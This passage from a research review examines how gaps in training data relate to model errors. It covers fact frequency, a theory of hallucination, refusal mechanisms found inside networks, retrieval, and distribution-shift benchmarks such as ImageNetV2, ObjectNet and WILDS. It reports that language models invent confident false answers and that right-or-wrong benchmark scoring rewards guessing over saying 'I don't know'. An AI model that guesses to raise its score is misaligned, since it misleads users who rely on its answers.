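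This experiment is much stronger evidence than the curve, but it doesn't separate the effect of deleting the relevant documents from the effect of training less. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general, and the researchers looked only at questions whose documents had been deleted. A third model, trained without a random 30% of the collection, would have separated the two effects. The deletions are still the more likely cause of the drop on these questions, because it was large and the general decline was slight.

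Deleting the documents that state a fact may also leave others from which a model can work it out. According to *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), text that isn't about a particular question can still contain enough information for a model to learn the answer or make an educated guess. A page about Florentine exiles might suggest Dante's birthplace without stating it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filter a whole subject area out of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They aim to build a safeguard into models whose parameters anyone can download. Such a filter also removes much of the related text from which a model might have worked out a deleted fact. Questions outside the subject area serve as a control, because a model that is weaker in general should do worse on those too.

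### Pictures and captions

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did a similar count for 34 models that connect images with text. These included versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. Developers often describe CLIP as "zero-shot", meaning that it can sort pictures into classes without training on labelled examples of those classes. The researchers counted how often the classes had still appeared in its training data.

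They took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, including objects such as "goldfish" and activities such as "brushing teeth". For each concept, they searched the captions for the words and ran an automatic tagger on the images. They counted an example only if the concept appeared in both, because captions are unreliable. In 5% to 36% of examples, depending on the collection, the caption and the image had no concept in common.

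Accuracy on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training examples of it. Suppose a model recognises 40% of pictures of a concept after training on 1,000 examples, and each tenfold increase in examples adds ten percentage points. It would then need 9,000 more examples to reach 50%, and another 90,000 to reach 60%.

Models might be more accurate on common concepts because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million. Accuracy fell considerably, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions, which had a different mix of concepts.

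They then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested were less accurate on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Part of that drop may be because the concepts are hard to tell apart, since people also struggle to tell one small brown snake from another. Among the larger models, accuracy on the rare concepts was about 1.6 points higher for each additional point on ImageNet, so the gap was smaller for models that did better on ImageNet.

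The title is stronger than the data supports. A logarithmic scale can't show a count of zero, so the line covers underrepresented concepts but not missing ones. Each point on it is also an average over many concepts, which hides how much they differ. Kandpal and colleagues' curve also excludes zero counts, because they discarded questions with no relevant documents, assuming that the matching had failed.

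### Newer language models

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) also tested facts missing from the training data in *NanoKnow*. They used nanochat, a family of small language models whose pretraining data is all public, and searched the 97 million documents in that data for answers to two sets of questions. Another language model read the passages they found and rejected coincidental matches, such as a page that mentions Rihanna but not the song the question is about. About two thirds of the questions in one set, Natural Questions, had an answer in the data.

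A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% of those questions, but to only 0.8% of the questions whose answers the researchers couldn't find in the training data. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. Some of the questions without answers in the data would be hard for anyone, such as one that asks who won "last year's" basketball championship without naming the year. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if a model can learn facts that follow no pattern only when they appear in its training data.

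Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than fifty supporting documents in the training data as on questions with one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such increase. Gu and colleagues suggest that they lacked the capacity to memorise. But these models were right only 2% to 3% of the time on Natural Questions even when given a passage containing the answer, so they may have been bad at answering questions in general.

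Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automatic system compared 8,913 references with real publications. The main analysis covers 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ *P* + β · log₁₀ *S* + γ)

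Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and for 74% to 94% within single model families. In the middle of the curve, having ten times as many works on a topic raises quality by about 0.08, while making a Llama model ten times as large raises it by about 0.22. A tenfold increase in works therefore raises quality about as much as making the model 2.3 times as large.

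The researchers propose that a model stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts interfere with one another. In their account, repetition strengthens a fact and a larger model reduces the interference. They acknowledge that their results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. Another weakness is that *S* comes from a catalogue of publications, not from the models' training data. *S* also measures how many correct answers exist. Some topics had millions of works and others fewer than 50, so a partly recalled title could match far more real papers on a broad topic.

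Neither study disputes that models tend to be more accurate on facts that appear more often in training data, but *LMEnt* (2025) shows that this trend is only a loose guide to individual facts. Between checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart, models learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared one to ten times in that interval, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. Counting how often facts appear is therefore useful for estimating accuracy over many questions, but much less useful for explaining one wrong answer.

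### Why a model invents a birthday

Low accuracy on rare facts is a bigger problem because models often produce a plausible falsehood, known as a hallucination, instead of leaving the question unanswered. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and getting three different wrong dates, even though they told it to answer only if it knew.

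Pretraining produces a base model, which imitates the text it was trained on. If that text contains many sentences like "X was born on 7 March", the model learns to complete such sentences with a date. If a person's birthday never appeared in that text, the model has no basis for choosing one date over another, but it is still most likely to continue with a date.

How often this happens depends on how many people are missing, and that seems impossible to find out from the data that lacks them. A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it from the people who appear exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays:

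| People | Statements about each | Statements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

Of the 1,000 statements, 200 are about a person who appears only once. A statement removed at random therefore has a 20% chance of being about someone the other 999 don't mention. The next statement from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so it also has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

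A model that has memorised all 1,000 statements and guesses a date for everyone else is wrong on about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of new statements. The 20% is a share of statements rather than people. In the table, 200 of the 320 people (63%) appear once, but they account for only a fifth of the statements.

No distribution shift is involved here, just as none is involved when a collection of photographs misses many rare road signs by chance. The error rate will be higher if users ask about obscure people more often than the web mentions them.

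### From recognising errors to making them

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on errors for any base model, including one that doesn't simply memorise. They start from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Call the set of valid statements *V* and the set of plausible errors *E*, and let |*V*| and |*E*| be their sizes. Any language model can act as a judge if we accept every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. The test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of errors picked uniformly from *E*. Then

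rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ is the difference between two shares: the share of training text that the judge accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts.

The proof adds the rates of the judge's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid text. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the fraction of *E* that the judge accepts is at most the probability that the model generates one of those errors. The share of training text that the judge rejects is within δ of the share of the model's output below the threshold. That output consists of errors and valid statements, and the valid statements have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The two rates therefore add up to at most the rate at which the model generates errors, plus |*V*|/|*E*|, plus δ. Errors and valid text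 each make up half the test, so the overall rate of misjudged statements is half the sum of the two rates.

If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the judge can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it is wrong about half the time. If a fifth of the test is about such people, the judge is wrong on at least about 10% of statements, and the model's error rate when generating answers is at least about 20%, minus the two corrections. The first correction is small for birthdays because there are so many wrong dates.

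The second correction, δ, is small if the model is calibrated in a weak sense, meaning that the text it generates falls above the threshold as often as real text does. Pretraining encourages this because, if δ is not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant and rescaling would reduce the training loss. Training that can make this adjustment therefore tends to remove the difference.

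The full theorem for arbitrary facts also subtracts a correction for sample size, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* statements. For the 1,000 statements in the table, the correction is about 2.4, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate. With 100 million statements, the same share of one-off facts, and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.0% with 99% probability.

### How far the limit reaches

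The theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary, so no pattern helps a model predict the ones missing from its training data. Birthdays are close to arbitrary, but a person's name and country often suggest their native language, so a guess at the language will be right much more often than the 1 time in 365 expected for a birthday.

An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Vempala, required further assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier paper's basic bound depends on the size of the corpus and becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence by also assuming some regularity in how probable the unseen facts are. The result is therefore weaker for real text than a slogan like "language models must hallucinate" suggests.

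Calibration is the assumption most open to change. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human text poorly, so its δ would be large. Developers continue to train chat models after pretraining, often to reduce hallucinations, and this can destroy calibration, in which case the lower limit no longer applies.

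Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested both parts of the argument in controlled simulations. Hallucinations rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once. When the researchers deliberately worsened the model's calibration by giving more weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, hallucinations fell by half in some cases. This added no new facts to the data, so gaps in the data alone don't determine the number of false answers.

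Missing facts don't cause all hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, DeepSeek-V3's design explains the error better than a gap in its data does. Other false answers repeat mistakes in the training text.

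### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, but chat models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit at most.

Two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 64, even though the second gave 36 false answers and the first gave none. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

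The paper's remedy is to set a confidence threshold *t*, tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence *c* that answers will score *c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) The cautious model still scores 60, and the guessing model scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

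The arithmetic is right, but it only shows what a model tuned to such a benchmark should do. The paper doesn't test how much of the guessing in released models comes from such tuning. In an experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, Llama 2 7B guessed or abstained depending on which was rewarded more. This supports the idea for one small model. Three of the four people who made the argument work at OpenAI, so they know how developers use benchmarks, but they also have some interest in an explanation that spreads the blame over the whole field.

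### When a name is half familiar

Developers train chat models to decline some questions, and researchers have looked inside the network for the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many learned features, few of which are active at once.

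Some learned features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four entity types. One was active for "Yellow Submarine" by the Beatles, and another for the invented "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smaller chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

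The researchers found these features in the base model, before it was trained to decline questions. This suggests that pretraining produces a signal for unfamiliar names, and that later training connects it to refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed plain text as a base model, it wrote that "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, played pickleball, but as an assistant it declined to name a sport. In the assistant setting, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress that group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess.

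The model's default refusal can fail without anyone interfering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which partly suppressed the refusal. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

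Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy case is a little different because the false answer fits his field very well. The model had evidently learned something about him, but not the titles of his papers. Similarly, Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents about a person did not predict accuracy when the person and the answer rarely appeared together.

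On this account, models should give confident false answers most often about moderately famous names. They should still refuse by default when a name is very obscure, and they should have learned enough facts about famous names to answer correctly. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), an older comparison, is consistent with part of this. As entities became more obscure, accuracy fell for both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, but the share of false answers fell for GPT-4 and rose for Llama 2. A model can therefore become less accurate on rarer facts without inventing more of them, so measuring how often it invents facts requires measuring how often it declines to answer.

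The evidence from inside the models is still thin. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they applied it to a simplified replacement for the real network. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. It is reasonable to infer that half-familiar names appear moderately often in the training data, but neither team counted how often the names occur there.

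### Looking the answer up

A developer can also supply the missing fact when the question arrives. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and puts them into the model's input. The model can then draw the answer from those passages instead of from its training, and developers can add new facts to the searchable collection without retraining the model.

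Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models relevant text to read largely removes the disadvantage of rare facts. With three Wikipedia paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search, their models were more accurate however often a fact appeared in the training data, and accuracy improved most for rare facts. When the researchers supplied the correct paragraph themselves, the models were most accurate on the rarest facts, as people were. The keyword search was slightly worse at finding rare facts, so accuracy still depended partly on frequency because of the search.

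In *NanoKnow*, Gu and colleagues measured how far a supplied passage helps when the answer was also somewhere in the training data. These are the exact-match scores of one model with 2.2 billion parameters:

| Questions | No passage | Passage from the training data | The test's own passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.0% | 50.3% | None available |
| SQuAD | 16.7% | 51.2% | 72.1% |

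Giving the model a passage from the training data doubled or tripled its accuracy, but about half of its answers were still wrong. Even with the test's own passage, it missed more than a quarter of the SQuAD answers. Exact matching counts some acceptable wordings as errors, but scores from a language model judge were only a few points higher. Even with a passage, the NanoKnow models did better on facts that had appeared in pretraining than on facts that had not, and better on facts that had appeared often. Adding irrelevant passages alongside the right one lowered accuracy, and adding more lowered it further.

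These models are very small by 2026 standards, so the percentages don't apply to commercial assistants that search the web, though the possible causes of an error do. When an assistant with a search tool gives a false answer, the fact may be missing from the pages it can search, the search may have missed the right page, or the model may have misread the page. Counting documents in the training data can't show which of these happened.

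Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about scoring applies to any language model, with or without retrieval. If a search finds nothing useful and the benchmark gives no credit for answering "I don't know", a guess still has the higher expected score.

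## Benchmarks that test models on new kinds of data

Researchers can test a model on new kinds of data even if they have access only to the finished model and can't examine its training data. They collect new examples, run the model on them without further training, and compare its accuracy with that on an ordinary held-out test set. Because the model is the same in both tests, any difference beyond chance must come from the test data. Lower accuracy on the new examples doesn't prove that something was missing from the training data, since those examples may be harder.

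### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build new test sets that differed as little as possible from the originals. ImageNet's makers had searched for each class by name on photo-sharing sites such as Flickr and paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed it. The researchers repeated this process with the same instructions and with Flickr photographs from about the same years, producing a test set of 10,000 photographs called ImageNetV2. They also made 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes.

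Every model was less accurate on the new images, by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance can't explain this, because the margin for 10,000 images is only about one point. Another suspect was a decade of competition on the same test images. Developers had kept the versions that scored well on them, so the old scores might have been too high. Recent models had the most opportunity to benefit from this and should therefore have gained little on the new images. In fact, they gained slightly more. The ImageNet results lay close to a straight line:

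new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

By this formula, a model that scores 70% on the old test gets 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% gets 68.6%. The progress on the old test was therefore real, although Recht and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use of the test images could still have inflated every score by the same amount.

The remaining possibility was the images themselves. About ten workers had looked at each candidate photograph, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it. The researchers made three versions of the new test set from the same pool, all with correct labels.

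| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each one | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The drop disappeared on the version with the clearest pictures. The 14-point spread between the versions is about as large as the spread among nearly all the neural networks tested.

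The researchers had matched the first version's selection frequencies to ImageNet's. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the first version was still harder, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people would select a picture. Suppose 90% of people would select a clear picture and 60% would select an ambiguous one. ImageNet, which its makers had already filtered, might be 80% clear pictures, and the unfiltered pool from Flickr only 30%. Among pictures that exactly eight of ten workers selected, about 14% of those from ImageNet would be ambiguous, compared with 59% of those from the pool. The new pictures would therefore be harder on average at the same measured frequency.

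Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers look at each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas in the original measurements ImageNetV2's average had been slightly higher. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Most of the best-known accuracy drop in this field therefore seems to come from pictures that people also find less clear, and that part of the drop is not evidence of a gap in the training data. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 result less well, because Recht and colleagues found that people were about as accurate on the new images that models did worst on as on the original images.

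### Household objects in random positions

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately varies how and where objects are photographed. Photographs that people share online usually show a chair upright, from a normal height, in a room where chairs belong. The researchers instead paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph objects in their own homes. For each picture, software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and drew a box on the phone's screen to show how the object should lie. The workers saw no example pictures, because these might have led them to choose similar-looking objects.

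About half of the 95,824 photographs failed the checks, many because workers who didn't own the object had photographed one on a screen. The remaining 50,000 show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Six networks trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on the photographs of those 113 classes than on ImageNet's own pictures. In a preliminary test, seven people were about 95% accurate, so the objects were recognisable to humans.

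This is better evidence of a gap than ImageNetV2, because random rooms and rotations produce many of the combinations that ImageNet lacks. How much each contributed is less clear. Barbu and colleagues report a 15-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between rotations and 15 between camera angles, and conclude that these explain much of the drop. But they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, so which room came out best was partly due to chance. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If a network is right 29% of the time, as one of theirs was overall, chance alone would produce a difference of about 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms, even if the room made no difference. For three camera angles, chance would account for about 10 of the 15 points.

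*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, raises the further objection that the networks received whole scenes, some cluttered with several objects, instead of only the part that showed the labelled object. A network that names the table under a teapot is wrong by ObjectNet's scoring, but it may still have recognised the teapot. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly central and unobstructed, so the two sides disagree about how cluttered the pictures are.

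Retraining one network's last layer on some of the new photographs raised its accuracy from 29% to 39% with 8 images per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. As with Waterbirds, the network must already have computed some useful features that its last layer wasn't using. Retraining didn't restore all of the lost accuracy, which may be because the network never learned some of the features it needed, although clutter in the photographs would also lower accuracy.

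### Ten datasets from practice

ObjectNet's odd rotations are rare in ordinary life. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets whose shifts arise in normal use, for example when a hospital adopts a model that its developers trained on other hospitals' data. In some datasets, the test data comes from sources that are absent from training. In others, it comes from groups that are present but may be rare, and the score is the one for the worst group. These are six of the ten:

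| Task and measure | What is different in the test | Score for comparison | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in automatic camera photographs (F1, counting each species equally) | Cameras absent from training | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue images (accuracy) | A hospital absent from training | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Ears of wheat in field photographs (accuracy) | Countries absent from training | 63.3 | 49.6 |
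| Land use in satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxic online comments (accuracy) | Only the demographic group with the worst result | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completion of computer code (accuracy on method and class names) | Software projects absent from training | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Koh and colleagues made the comparison more carefully than most benchmark makers do. Wheat grows more densely in some countries than in others, and dense ears are harder to tell apart, so a model might do badly in a country even if it had trained on data from there. So for the wheat dataset, the satellite image dataset and two others, they trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the test setting. They kept the amount of training data similar by replacing some of the original examples instead of adding to them.

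For wheat, a model trained partly on images from the test countries scored 63.3, and one trained without such images scored 49.6. The test stays the same and the training data changes, as in experiments that deliberately remove a feature. These four results are the most direct evidence in WILDS that a gap in the training data caused errors.

Comparisons between an average and a worst group are the weakest. On one of the remaining datasets, which consists of product reviews, a model was correct on 71.9% of reviews overall but only 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Chance would produce part of that gap even if everyone's reviews were equally easy to get right. If the model had a 72% chance of being correct on every review and the test had 50 reviews from each person, the 10th percentile would still be about 64%.

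WILDS also can't show how often a shift causes errors, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops in performance. They left out other real shifts they had examined that caused no appreciable drop, such as a change of location when recognising objects in traffic, or a change to new users when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews.

The remedies that worked on artificial datasets did little here. Group DRO, which had worked well on Waterbirds, raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but it did slightly or much worse than ordinary training on the other nine datasets. This makes sense when the test data come from a hospital or camera that is absent from the training data, because giving more weight to the existing groups doesn't supply examples from a new one.

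### Accuracy on the line

The straight line in the ImageNetV2 results was surprising because the models were so different. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked whether other kinds of new data show the same pattern. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data.

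The points often lay almost exactly on a line. For CIFAR-10 and a second re-creation of its test set, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For the satellite images in WILDS, it accounted for 98.4% among 162 models. Training for longer, changing a network's size or using between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training data moved models along the line but not away from it. More familiar training data therefore improved scores on the new data only as much as the gain in the ordinary test score would suggest.

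The bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues doesn't predict this, since it only limits how far accuracy can fall. All the models on the line may lose 10 points or more, but their losses are predictable.

The lines are straighter on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Recht and colleagues had suggested an explanation in which every picture has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and a harder test lowers all results by the same amount on this scale. If that drop is half a unit, a model at 84.1% falls to 69.1%, while one at 97.7% falls only to 93.3%. The better model loses about 4 points instead of 15, although nobody has done anything to make it more robust.

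Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for a model of the data in which two classes form round clouds of points with spread σ in a space of *d* dimensions. The new data differs in three ways. The distance between the clouds' centres changes by a factor α, their spread changes by a factor γ, and a push of size β moves the centres in a random direction. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit scale, the following holds with probability at least 1 − *p* for a linear classifier:

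|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/*p*)/*d*)

A linear classifier sorts points by their position along a single direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a shift in a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to that one, so it hardly affects the answer. The right-hand side is therefore small, and only α/γ matters, and this ratio is the same for every model. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

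The proof requires the push to be unrelated to the models, so it doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the push after seeing them. In that case, models with the same ordinary accuracy can perform very differently. The same can happen when a shortcut stops working, because this affects only the models that rely on it.

### Where the line breaks

Accuracy on the tissue images in WILDS doesn't follow such a line. Among models with about 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each design's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. According to Miller and colleagues, the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Training the models on strongly altered copies of the images reduced but didn't eliminate the variation.

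Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the pattern, and a line accounted for only 44% of the variation among models. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, the figure rose to 93%. Their theory predicts this difference because it assumes that the spread of the data grows by the same proportion in all directions.

*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, so that the models that do best on the first do worst on the second. A model can fit a wrong label only by using features that have nothing to do with the right answer, and those features can mislead it when their distribution changes.

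*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) criticises the benchmarks themselves. Many of them are supposed to reveal which models rely on shortcuts. A suitable test would penalise such models, so accuracy on it should not rise in step with ordinary accuracy, but it does in most of the popular benchmarks.

In an invented example, network A uses both a bird's shape and its background. It is right 99% of the time when the two match and 70% of the time when they don't. Network B uses only the shape and is right 93% of the time in both cases.

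| Share of pictures where the background matches | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 97.6% | 93% |
| 85% | 94.7% | 93% |
| 50% | 84.5% | 93% |

On a benchmark where 85% of backgrounds match, network A would score higher than network B on both familiar and new data. Network B scores higher on new data only when fewer than about 79% of backgrounds match. Whether "accuracy on the line" appears therefore depends on how much the benchmark's makers weaken the shortcut.

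This doesn't make the original results wrong. If a shortcut remains useful in 85% of cases after release, network A is the better choice on average, as its ordinary test score suggests. But the results don't show that raising ordinary accuracy is enough in general, because researchers didn't sample the benchmarks at random from the shifts that occur in use. A developer who wants to know how well a model works at a particular hospital or with a particular camera still has to test it under those conditions.

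### Models trained on the web

A model lies above the line if it does better on new data than other models with the same accuracy on ordinary test data. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, attracted attention because it lost much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained networks when the test pictures were sketches or showed objects in unusual poses.

CLIP had far more training images than those networks, learned from captions instead of fixed labels, and used images from all over the web. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* and found that the variety of the training images accounted for almost all of CLIP's advantage. The captions and the size of the training set contributed little.

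More varied data doesn't always help. Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks first trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks did better overall on satellite images but stayed on the same line, while on the animal photographs they followed a different line. The researchers conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera in a forest, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

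If variety is the cause, CLIP may do well on sketches because it trained on sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the narrowest version of this explanation, that CLIP trained on near-copies of the test images. They removed the web images most similar to the test images until the rest were no more similar to them than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the remaining images kept most of their advantage, so near-copies were not the main reason for it. Udandarao and colleagues' test with near-copies removed also supported this conclusion.

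A training set without near-copies of the test sketches can still contain many other sketches. In a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered the training data down to natural photographs. CLIP models trained on these photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions than models trained on a similar amount of data in mixed styles.

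Together, these results suggest that CLIP can recognise a sketch of a teapot without having trained on nearly the same sketch, so it does more than match images to copies in its training data, but it still needs to have trained on sketches. A test of drawings is therefore out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs but not for CLIP, and comparing their drops in accuracy doesn't show that CLIP copes better with unfamiliar inputs.

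### When nobody can say what is new

With older benchmarks, researchers could assume the test data was new to a model because everyone knew the training set. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues anticipated that test pictures could end up in training data. They put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture, which testers have to remove before use, so that anyone could later search training collections for copies. Outsiders can't do this search if a company doesn't publish its training data.

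Even without deliberate copying, a benchmark's data can stop being new to models over time. ObjectNet's photographs were new to every network in 2019, but they have been on the web since, and so have discussions of what makes them difficult. Most of ImageNetV2's pictures were already on Flickr when the researchers collected them. A developer who trains a model on most of the web in 2026 may therefore unintentionally include both sets of images.

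Accuracy on familiar data, which serves as the baseline, can also be hard to measure. For a network trained only on ImageNet, a held-out part of ImageNet shows how well it does on inputs like its training data. Miller and colleagues note that once a model has also trained on other data, the held-out part is no longer familiar data in quite the same sense. For a language model trained on unpublished text, there is no obvious familiar test set. Outsiders can still measure its accuracy on recent data, but they have no clear baseline to compare it with.

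One response is to write test problems from scratch and keep them private. This prevents copying, but a private problem can still be of a familiar kind, as a new crossword is to someone who has solved a thousand others.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make the kind of task unfamiliar as well. Its tests are small interactive environments, like simple video games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which created the benchmark, reports that the best score by a leading AI model at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

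In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, the Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. The Foundation uses the same standard harness for every developer's models, so this is the score to compare with the others.

This rise could mean that models can now work out unfamiliar situations for themselves. The environments in the scored set are not public, and a player who doesn't know the rules has to discover them, so text memorised from the web is little direct help. A score of 62.7% is strong evidence against any claim that models of this kind can't do such tasks.

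The other interpretation is that training now covers these games. The format had been public for months by September, so developers could have built thousands of similar games and rewarded their models for solving them. A little training of the right kind can make a large difference, as it did with Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened, because the developers don't publish their training data.

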